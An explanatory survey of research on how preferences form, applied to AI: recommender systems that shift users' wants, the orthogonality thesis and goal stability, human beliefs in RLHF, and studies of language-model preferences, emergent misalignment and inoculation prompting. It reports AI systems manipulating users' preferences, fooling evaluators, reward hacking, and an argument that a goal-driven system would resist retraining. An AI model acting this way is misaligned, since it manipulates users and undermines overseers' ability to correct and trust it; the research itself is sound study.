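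In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people choose the worldview that shapes how they judge their experiences. In one problem in the paper's appendix, Bernheim and colleagues give the value of adopting a new worldview as

(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, resulting action) + λ × U(current worldview, resulting action),

where λ is the weight on the person's current worldview. Suppose a resident could decide for the town and knew how each project would change her. The hall would be worth 7(1 − λ) + 6λ = 7 − λ to her, and the ground 9(1 − λ) + 5λ = 9 − 4λ. She would choose the ground if λ is below ⅔ and the hall if it is above. Two residents who agree on every number in the table could therefore want different projects because one gives more weight to the person she is now.

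This theory describes how people choose preferences. It can help the council predict what residents would choose if they foresaw each project's effects, but the council would still need a reason to adopt one resident's λ rather than another's.

### How the preference formed

The remaining approach is to ask how people came to have their preferences. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those that people acquire through learning or by deliberately shaping their own character. One clue is whether people's preferences change back when their options do. If sports lovers lose interest in sport as soon as a concert hall opens, they had probably only resigned themselves to having no music. Those who still prefer sport after trying both for years have probably learned what they like.

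*Permissible preference purification* (2023) makes a related argument about people whose choices vary with context. Economists may be justified in correcting such a choice, but they must first establish what in the person's decision-making produced it.

The council could apply this test by asking how each project would change residents' preferences. Suppose the hall would win people over with optional free concerts, while the sports ground would succeed only because the council planned to close every other meeting place. The council would then have a reason to discount the later enthusiasm for sport. But if both projects offered free trials and left everything else open, both sets of preferences would pass. This test of the process can rule out a policy, but it often can't rank the policies that remain.

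In *Endogenous preferences: a challenge to constitutional political economy's normative foundation?*, Dold (2023) asks whether welfare analysis is still possible if preferences are unstable and adapt to circumstances. He examines recent proposals by Viktor Vanberg and von Weizsäcker, both of whom emphasise institutions. In *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy*, Dold notes that people often form preferences while choosing, so policy analysts may have no "true" preference to discover. Some researchers therefore favour measures that improve people's ability to choose for themselves. For example, the council might run a season of concerts and a season of sport on the field before asking residents what to build.

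### Why economists are wary of discounting preferences

Suppose 600 residents want the hall and 400 want the sports ground. A council that favours sport can make the ground win by 400 to 399 if it dismisses 201 of the votes for the hall, perhaps as the result of advertising or snobbery. Nearly every preference has a history that someone could object to, and officials are likely to look harder for distortion in preferences they dislike.

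Many economists therefore prefer to rely on people's actual choices, even when these are hard to interpret. Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, extended choice-based welfare analysis to people who choose inconsistently. They wanted to judge a person's welfare by what he would choose rather than by what "someone else would choose for him".

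The economist Robert Sugden argues that many attempts to work out what people would want if they made no mistakes wrongly assume that each person contains a rational agent with settled preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes up this critique and asks whether economists can still avoid paternalism. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, discuss a similar problem with nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. Supporters say nudges help people get what they themselves want, but that standard is unclear if the nudge also changes what they want.

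Other economists introduce an outside standard openly. *A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* combines the usual measure of social welfare with a second ranking based on virtue. The council could then choose between the hall and the ground, but only after deciding whether music or sport makes people more virtuous.

The worry about paternalism is a good reason to limit what a judge may discount, but it does not make present preferences neutral. Whatever the council does with the field, even leaving it empty, will affect what residents come to like. A reasonable safeguard would be to announce in advance which influences disqualify a preference and apply the test equally to both sides. Von Weizsäcker thought society might have to challenge its members' preferences, but nobody should dictate values from a "superior" point of view.

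### AI systems that influence their users' wants

A company that runs a video app may have to make the town's choice separately for each user. Suppose a user could become a fan of either music or sport, depending on what the app recommends, and would then rate her videos as in the table. If the company trains its recommendation system to obtain the highest later ratings, the system will tend to turn her into a sports fan, because she would then rate her videos 9 rather than 7. The company would be treating the two ratings as comparable only because both are out of ten.

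In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argued that most methods for aligning AI systems with human values ignore this problem because they treat preferences as static. If a user changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. But her preferences may also change through drift, a deliberate decision or a transformation of her values, and the new ones need not be better informed. A system that serves only her current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways, and one that combines her past, present and future preferences needs a weight for each.

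Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general-purpose AI assistant with the norms of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants and help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which of two hard options is better. It would also let her values develop without manipulating them. The video app would offer the user both kinds of video and let her explore. This is a way of judging the process, so someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society must do so collectively. They note that developers already train language models on human judgements of whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and see this as a step towards their proposal.

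Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions should represent people's values in a form that distinguishes them from addictions and passing fads. They also argue that economists who "launder" preferences to remove mistakes already rely on value judgements from outside the theory, such as what counts as full information. Their approach makes those judgements explicit. They point to some early uses, but describe it as "still mostly theoretical".

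Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on a model by Micah Carroll and colleagues in which an AI system can change its user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues used the model to show that existing training methods already favour preferences from different times. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour the user's early preferences, while training on human ratings favours later ones. Recommendation systems usually favour whatever engages the user immediately.

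Carroll and colleagues also considered a rule that permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user might have. In the town, both projects pass this test. But suppose music lovers would value the quiet field at 4 and sports lovers, who could play on it, at 3. The hall fails because sports lovers value it at only 2, and the ground fails because music lovers value it at only 3. The council would have to leave the field empty, although music lovers and sports lovers would each prefer at least one of the projects. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always passes.

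They instead accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose five constraints on how they may do so:

- The system must not create too much conflict between a user's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- The user must not regret the result too much when she looks back on it.
- The system may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
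- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where these affect what she wants.
- When it is uncertain what she wants, it should favour actions that keep her options open.

The second constraint does not decide between the hall and the ground, since residents would endorse either, but the third might. One of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest adds up the sizes of the changes in a person's values. A resident now values the hall at 6 and the ground at 5. Building the hall would shift these values by 1 + 2 = 3, and building the ground would shift them by 4 + 4 = 8, so a limit of 5 would allow only the hall. But if we again double the numbers in the music lover's row, the shift from building the hall becomes 8 + 1 = 9, larger than the ground's. Designers would therefore have to choose a common scale before the limit meant anything.

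Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline helps prevent manipulation but is inadequate if the user is already addicted, since helping her might require a large change in what she wants.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work, and warns that an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Ruan would therefore judge a system by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, including their health, relationships and control over their own lives. For the town, this would mean asking which project left residents healthier or with more friends, whatever they had come to like. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh health against friendship,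 and Ruan leaves formalising and calibrating the theory for later work.

These proposals differ considerably from common practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

Neither Kanwal and Tran nor Ruan reports an experimental test of the proposed framework. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that online platforms influence people. In one experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In another, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows that users' preferences changed, since expressed emotions can be temporary and polarisation may reflect beliefs.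 Kanwal and Tran also report that correcting students' mistaken theories about learning changed their educational preferences. This supports the idea that beliefs affect what people want from a system, but does not test whether the five constraints would protect them.

Researchers could test the limit on influence by randomly assigning users to a recommendation system with or without the limit. Months later, they could measure the users' relevant beliefs and their choices on a different service to see whether the limit reduced lasting changes in preference. The designers would still have to decide on other grounds how much change to allow.

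## Which kinds of independence can be claimed for an AI system's goals?

A textbook AI agent chooses actions much as Savage's theory describes. It uses a probability model to predict what will follow from each action and a utility function to score the results, then takes the action with the highest expected score. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, explains that AI researchers took this design from economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed expected-utility theory and Savage extended it to subjective probabilities. He quotes a description of the field's aim as building a "synthetic homo economicus", an artificial version of the perfectly rational agent in economic models.

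Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute a trip takes. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, while the back road always takes 35. If the chance of a jam is one in four, the motorway takes 30 minutes on average, and the robot chooses it. If a traffic report raises the chance to one in two, the average rises to 40 minutes, and the robot takes the back road. The penalty per minute stays the same because the designer wrote it into the program and nothing the robot learns can alter it. The robot's goal is therefore exogenous, stable, separable from its beliefs and causally independent of what it learns. Many arguments about AI risk start from an agent of this kind, such as one that maximises the number of paperclips whatever it learns about the world.

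Developers build most current systems differently. They write an objective, such as a penalty for each photograph a network mislabels, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until it does well. Naudé treats such penalties and rewards as equivalent to a utility function, but the objective is part of the training process, and the finished network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. It is therefore an open question whether a trained system has the four properties that the robot has by design.

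### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an influential paper on the goals of advanced AI, proposed the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently across possible agents, so that almost any degree of intelligence could exist alongside "more or less any final goal". A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could far exceed people in all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

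Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that developers could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choice.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths and act on them. David Hume would have denied this because he thought beliefs could not motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom replies that the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a brilliant planner might lack the ability to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way,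 except when it will occur on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but it need not make the man worse at planning.

Someone could reject the thesis by redefining intelligence to include moral insight, but that wouldn't make a skilled planner with a harmful goal any less possible.

The thesis compares possible agents, whereas the four claims about exogeneity, stability, separability and causal independence concern a particular agent or a model of it. Similarly, a person of almost any height could have almost any native language, but this doesn't imply that native languages have no causes, that nobody ever loses one, or that height and language are uncorrelated across the world.

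Suppose a company trains two equally capable systems, one to please customers and the other to make money by trading, and each acquires the corresponding goal. The goals are endogenous in any model that explains the training. If later experience changes them, they are also neither stable nor causally independent. If the trading system treats profitable events as more likely than its evidence warrants, its beliefs and goals are not separable. The orthogonality thesis could be true in all these cases, because systems with the same level of ability still have different goals.

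Evidence that training forms a system's goals therefore doesn't refute the thesis. Such evidence even supports the thesis if it shows that different training gives equally able systems different goals. Evidence against the thesis would have to show that ability restricts goals, for example that every system above a certain level of ability ended up with the same terminal goal however developers trained it. Even then, a defender could say that other combinations of ability and goal were possible but hard to build. Because the thesis is so difficult to refute, developers can learn very little from it about which goal their next system will have.

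### Would a terminal goal stay fixed?

Bostrom argues separately that advanced agents would tend to keep their final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an agent should revise whenever it finds a better means to its final goals.

He lists exceptions here too. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, or drop a part of its goal that takes up memory and hardly ever matters. People sometimes accept such changes knowingly. A woman who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, though she doesn't particularly like children now.

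The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, asked why an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have a fixed terminal goal. He thought writers on AI safety usually assumed a structure he called a wrapper, in which a single unchanging goal controls all of a system's abilities and nothing that happens inside those abilities can alter the goal. But the wrapper does not explain why the system is good at anything. A paperclip maximiser that plays chess well does so because it has a routine for winning at chess, which the goal of making paperclips does not supply.

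People are his main counterexample. They plan across many areas of life, and became far more capable than other apes, without a fixed goal governing everything they do. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change. He accepts that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but this doesn't explain how it came to have a wrapper. Arguments that advanced systems would develop consistent preferences don't show that their goals would stay fixed, because a system could have a consistent ranking every day and a different one each week. He cares about the answer because a system without a wrapper might be open to persuasion, as people are.

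Defenders of the assumption reply that goals may start out unstable and become stable later. Suppose a system that runs a farm wants only apples in odd months and only wheat in even months. Every month it tears out the previous month's crop, so nothing ever ripens. Binding itself to divide the land would yield half a harvest of each crop, and making its current goal permanent would yield a full harvest of the crop it now wants. In any month, either change would serve its current goal better than carrying on. A farmer choosing between systems would also discard this one for a steadier one, so selection could favour stable goals even if no system modified itself.

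The self-modification argument works only if the system foresees that its goal will change, cares now about later harvests and can alter itself. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's essay doubted that even extremely powerful systems would face much pressure towards a fixed goal. The same reasoning would imply that people automatically become strategic about their whole lives, which they don't. The commenter added that what a neural network learns depends enormously on its training data, so an argument that ignores the data is unlikely to predict the network's goals.

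Even if selection produces stable goals, it may not produce the goal that developers selected for. A comment on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a post that argued from selection pressure, points out that a smart enough agent could pass the test while pursuing something that only correlates with what the test rewards. A farm system whose goal was high yields might deliver the same crops for years as one whose goal was the farmer's approval.

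The reply gives a plausible reason for goals to become more stable, but it does not show how strong the tendency is in any actual system. A goal that became stable this way would still be endogenous, like the love of classical music that a child acquires from piano lessons and keeps for life.

### A utility function for any behaviour

A competent system need not have a fixed goal just because its behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function. Such a function is easy to write down for an AI system. Economists met the same problem when Jacobs objected that they could always make preferences look stable by adding more to the utility function.

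Let a history h be everything the system observes and does over its lifetime, and let π be the rule that gives its action after each sequence of observations. Define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

The system always follows π, so it gets the highest possible utility, 1. This works for the farm system that never harvests and for a robot that only twitches. If a system acts at random, giving every history the same utility makes all its behaviour optimal. The function U never changes, so even the farm system has a fixed goal on this description.

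Nobody can use U to predict what a system will do, because writing U down requires already knowing what the system does in every situation. U does not reveal the system's beliefs either, since the system gets a utility of 1 whatever probabilities it assigns to events.

Bostrom's well-known argument about AI risk is that agents with many different final goals would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because these are useful for almost anything. Concluding that a system will seek resources requires a premise about what its utility depends on, such as the number of paperclips in the world. The argument is plausible for a system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible, but the twitching robot already has the maximum utility and would gain nothing from money or more computers.

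With such a premise, the theory can be tested. If the farm system's utility increased with the size of its harvests and depended on nothing else, it would stop tearing out its crops, and anyone could check whether it did. Likewise, whether an AI system's goals are fixed can be tested only once someone specifies which outcomes the goals concern.

### Beliefs mixed into human feedback

Developers often need to infer what people want from what they choose, as economists do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person may watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and say which she prefers. An algorithm then fits a reward function, which plays the role of a utility function, to her choices, and the developers train the system to maximize this reward. The usual method assumes that she judges a clip only by what happens in it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial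 Trajectories*, argue that she will also consider what is likely to happen next.

In one example, a robot looks for treasure along a row of seven squares. It starts on square 2, and the treasure, worth 10 points, is on square 7. The robot loses one point for each step. In clip A, it takes one step left to square 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right to square 4.

If the person thinks there are walls at both ends, she expects the robot to need six more steps after clip A and three after clip B. Clip A is worth −1 + 10 − 6 = 3 to her and clip B is worth −2 + 10 − 3 = 5, so she chooses B. If she thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she expects it to need only one more step after clip A. Clip A is then worth −1 + 10 − 1 = 8, and she chooses A, although her goal is the same in both cases.

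An algorithm that uses only what happens within the clips cannot explain why she would choose B, which costs more, unless it assumes she likes the squares on the right. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed another method that allows for her expectations but assumes they are correct. If the algorithm's model includes the walls but she doesn't know about them, it will infer from her choice of A that she values the left end of the row.

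Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by

Σ r(s, a) + V(final state),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, added up over the clip. V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of how much reward will follow. They call this sum the bootstrapped return.

They prove that this form can separate her goals from her beliefs under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses her ranking of gambles over endless courses of events. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. She must imagine every future by the same rules, and the starting point must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. If both axioms hold, then for any r and V that fit all her choices between clips, r expresses her real goals, however mistaken V is.

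In the earlier example, we could not separate the two farmers' beliefs from their preferences using their insurance choices, because probability multiplied the value of money in every state. Here V is added at the end of a clip, so it cancels when two clips end in the same place. If two clips both end on square 4 but only one damages a flower bed, her choice between them shows how much she minds the damage, whatever she believes about the walls.

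Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one thought it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when the clips in each pair ended on the same square. But the simulated people chose according to the method's own formula, so the test doesn't show whether real people choose this way. The method also uses one V for all comparisons, which would not fit someone who found out about the walls halfway through.

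People also have beliefs about how capable the system is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff, which is better for an expert driver, or a longer road inland, which is better for one that makes mistakes. Someone who overrates the car may teach it to take the cliff road, where it will crash.

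To see whether such beliefs affect feedback, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of the car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with one car driving faster and the other more cautiously in each pair. The final analysis included 46 people in each group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

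Written comments suggested that the crash had lowered people's opinion of the car, so a change in belief is a reasonable explanation. But seeing a crash could also make people care more about safety, and their choices between clips don't separate the two effects.

In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the person judging it assumed it would. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.36 on average if the judge knew this and −8.45 if the judge assumed it was flawless. The agent usually scored best when the judge's beliefs were correct, but when only one move in ten was random, it did better with a judge who thought it flawless.

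A person may also be wrong about what a system has already done. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to hold the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and people rewarded it. Lang and Forré suggest interpreting such feedback based on what the person believed had happened. If she thought the hand held the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping.

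This still leaves some ambiguity if her beliefs vary too little. Suppose she gives 5 points to every clip in which she believes the hand is near the ball and holding it. She might value the grasp at 5 and nearness at 0, or the grasp at 3 and nearness at 2. If she gives 0 points to a clip in which she believes the hand is near but empty, she must value the grasp at 5 and nearness at 0. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the clips cover every combination of features that can occur.

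To use this result, developers need to know what she believed. Lang and Forré concede that they cannot model her beliefs exactly, and tentatively suggest using large AI models to build an adequate substitute. Errors can also come from the learner. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses learning when part of the environment is hidden, and shows how errors in the learner's model of the environment lead to errors in the reward it learns.

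### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example to show why an AI assistant has to separate terminal goals from instrumental ones. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her assistant watches. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In Stigler and Becker's terms, the vegetables may be a good that Alice uses to produce health, as a concertgoer uses a ticket to produce music appreciation.

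Marklund and colleagues show that confusing the two can produce the worst possible result, even though a system that values the means will at least start in the right direction. In their example, a system moves between three states. With numbers filled in, the rewards might be as follows.

| State | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 5 |
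| End | 100 | 100 |

When the system tries to leave the common state, it succeeds one time in a hundred and arrives at the means. It can stay there or go on to the end, which sends it back to the common state. A system that pursues the end spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step.

Under the mistaken rewards, the same behaviour earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step. But staying at the means earns 5 a step, so a system that maximises the mistaken reward goes there and never leaves. Its true reward is then −1 a step, the lowest possible. Any mistaken reward above 1 for the means would have the same effect, even though the end is worth 100.

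Human feedback can easily produce this mistake, because reaching the means greatly improves future prospects. Counting everything that follows, being at the means is worth about 97 points more than being in the common state, and being at the end is worth about 99 points more. If people compare clips by where they lead, but the algorithm treats their choices as judgments of only what the clips show, it will give the means almost as much reward as the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks states exactly by these future prospects when people compare single moves from the same state and there is enough data linking all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of true reward and future prospects. With the numbers above, a weight of just over 2 per cent on future prospects is enough to keep the system at the means permanently.

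The proof covers only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be such an exact mixture. They think the problem is likely where a system can't reach the end goal often but can repeat or prolong a useful step towards it. They cite an experiment with learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The trained system climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Resisting the urge for a minute is progress, but a therapist rewarded for such minutes could keep producing them without curing the patient.

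A system that has learned to value the means may plan well and have accurate beliefs about the ladder. More information about the game would not make it leave the top rung, because people's instrumental goal has become its terminal goal.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Economists who study how institutions form preferences usually have to wait for an event such as the division of Germany. AI developers choose the training themselves, so they can train two copies of a system with a single difference between them and compare the results. It may be reasonable for someone who only uses the finished system to treat its goals as exogenous, but not for its developers, because their own choices help cause those goals.

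But choosing the training is different from choosing the goal. A developer can reward a farm system for high yields and still get one that seeks the farmer's approval. Parents and schools have the same difficulty, but they know from experience roughly how children turn out, and developers have much less experience with new kinds of system.

A second difference is that a neural network usually acquires its knowledge and its goals in one process, which adjusts the same set of numerical weights. In the delivery robot, the traffic report changed one number and could not affect the penalty for delay. But an example of a polite reply may both teach a language model what politeness is and make it more polite. Developers therefore can't assume that a system's goals will stay the same when it learns new facts, unlike the utilities of Karni's Bayesian agents, which don't change when the agents hear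 news.

This is a reason to doubt causal independence, but it doesn't settle whether beliefs and goals are separable in the finished system. One training process could produce a network with distinct parts for prediction and evaluation, just as one childhood gives a person both knowledge and tastes. It could also produce something like a single table of actions and scores, with no part that represents either beliefs or goals.

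Finally, critics such as Gintis hoped that better institutions would help people develop better preferences, which is partly why they stressed that institutions form preferences. For an AI system, the corresponding hope is that developers can correct whatever goals training has produced. But if training formed a goal, that shows only that different training could have led to a different one. The goal may still be harmful, and later training may not easily remove it. If the system had a settled goal and foresaw the retraining, it would have the reason to resist that Bostrom describes. The delivery robot's goal came from outside, and nothing the robot learns can alter it, yet it would be much easier to correct because the designer would only have to change one line of code.

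## What happens to a language model's preferences when its training or situation changes?

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant. To find out whether new training has changed its preferences, researchers have to measure them before and after. They usually take an approach similar to Savage's, collecting many of the model's choices and fitting a utility function to them.

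### Measuring preferences by pairwise choice

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which each model would prefer. They repeated most questions ten times and varied the order of the options, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. In the utility function they fitted, each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

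Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the fall in poverty Φ(1) = 84 per cent of the time. If the function also predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model's answers come close to a single ranking.

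Larger models came closer to a consistent ranking. A model answering at random would rank three outcomes in a circle (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The largest models also tended to follow their rankings when they answered freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

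The fitted numbers can reflect a model's beliefs as well as its preferences. For example, one of the outcomes is a national carbon tax in the United States, and a model might rank it highly only because it predicts that the tax would limit warming.

The rankings of more capable models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train these models on much the same text, so the similarity may not count against the orthogonality thesis.

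### How much depends on the question?

In an earlier study, GPT-4o's choices between lives in 11 countries implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries. It again favoured some countries over others when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" every time when a five-point scale offered that as the middle answer.

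Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for indifference differently. They found that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome is listed first, so they averaged over both orders, which gives each outcome half the choices. GPT-4o's uneven treatment of countries remained after this averaging, so it probably reflects a real tendency. But a tendency that disappears when the model can decline to choose is a poor guide to how it would divide a hospital budget. "No preference" could equally be a stock answer that the model learned to give when asked to rank human lives. A better test would give it practical decisions in which nationality was an incidental detail.

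Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models an opinion survey and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them for reasons first shifted some ratings considerably.

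Yet Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions inside long software logs. The two results are compatible because the 500 outcomes range from a gift of ten dollars to a devastating asteroid impact, so a model could reverse many close comparisons and still produce nearly the same overall ranking.

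In these studies, the model's answer had no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, start work on the task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues, even when the answers were equally long. The difference was greater in more capable models.

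More capable models also had more consistent preferences about which questions to answer. The correlation between capability and circular choices was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the option in the first or second position. After the same exclusion, the correlation for a set of professional tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

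Wang and colleagues argue that developers had no reason to train models to avoid tedious work, since customers want to delegate it. The models' aversion to such work may also be role-play, because people often complain about it in the text that models learn from. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they could not find out when the aversion appeared.

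A preference for one task over another may also have little influence on anything else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026) fitted utilities to thousands of forced choices per model and reported that offering models outcomes they preferred had no reliable effect on how well they worked. A person who ranks £500 above £10 will usually work harder for the £500, so a language model's fitted utilities may describe a narrower disposition than a person's preferences do.

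### Narrow training with broad effects

Mazeika and colleagues showed that further training can change these rankings. They trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions kept back for testing. But these questions had the same form as the training questions, so the model may mainly have learned how to answer questions of that kind. Bowles's test is whether a change also appears outside the setting that produced it.

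Jan Betley and colleagues found a change that spread much further. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Betley's group fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further, on a small set of examples of an assistant writing insecure computer code. Afterwards, the models sometimes expressed hostility to humanity in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

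Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1. They also produced it by training on examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and on examples of an assistant expressing odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on closely matched examples without the odd feature, such as popular tastes in music, did not make the model misaligned, so fine-tuning in general can't be the cause.

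Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured how often it happens in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, then asked it eight harmless questions 100 times each. Another model graded the answers. Averaged over three training runs, 15.0 per cent of answers were coherent but clearly misaligned after the medical training, and 17.0 per cent after the financial training.

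These results meet the first part of Bowles's test, because the behaviour changed in conversations unlike the training examples. They don't show that the model acquired a harmful goal. It may instead have learned to write as a careless or malicious character would, and Nutter and colleagues cite research that traces the effect to such a persona. Or it may have become more likely to assume that users want harmful answers, which would be closer to a change in belief. Both explanations fit the fact that most answers stayed normal.

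Dangerous advice is just as dangerous to a user whether the model gives it while playing a role or in pursuit of a settled goal. The difference matters to a developer, because a different instruction may change a role much more easily than a settled goal.

Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in 2025 under conditions closer to ordinary commercial training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Some models learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. These models also behaved in seriously misaligned ways in other situations, according to the summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). When the training instructions presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to do it, but the wider misalignment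 did not appear.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues studied the same remedy in experiments where they could keep the training responses identical. In the simplest experiment, they rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters.

They then trained another copy on the same problems and answers, but put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Tested without that sentence, this copy answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting, because an instruction that brings out a trait during training makes the trait weaker afterwards.

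The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, score exploitation and odd tastes. When tested without that sentence, the models almost never gave broadly misaligned answers, although they still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

Adding just any sentence did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues compared four prompts on the insecure-code examples.

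| Prompt during training | Did it prevent broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Largely |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful and harmless | Largely |
| The assistant writes code and users often ask for it, but it is otherwise helpful and harmless | No |
| A meaningless string of symbols | No |

The second and third prompts are almost the same length and style, so the difference must come from the mention of the error.

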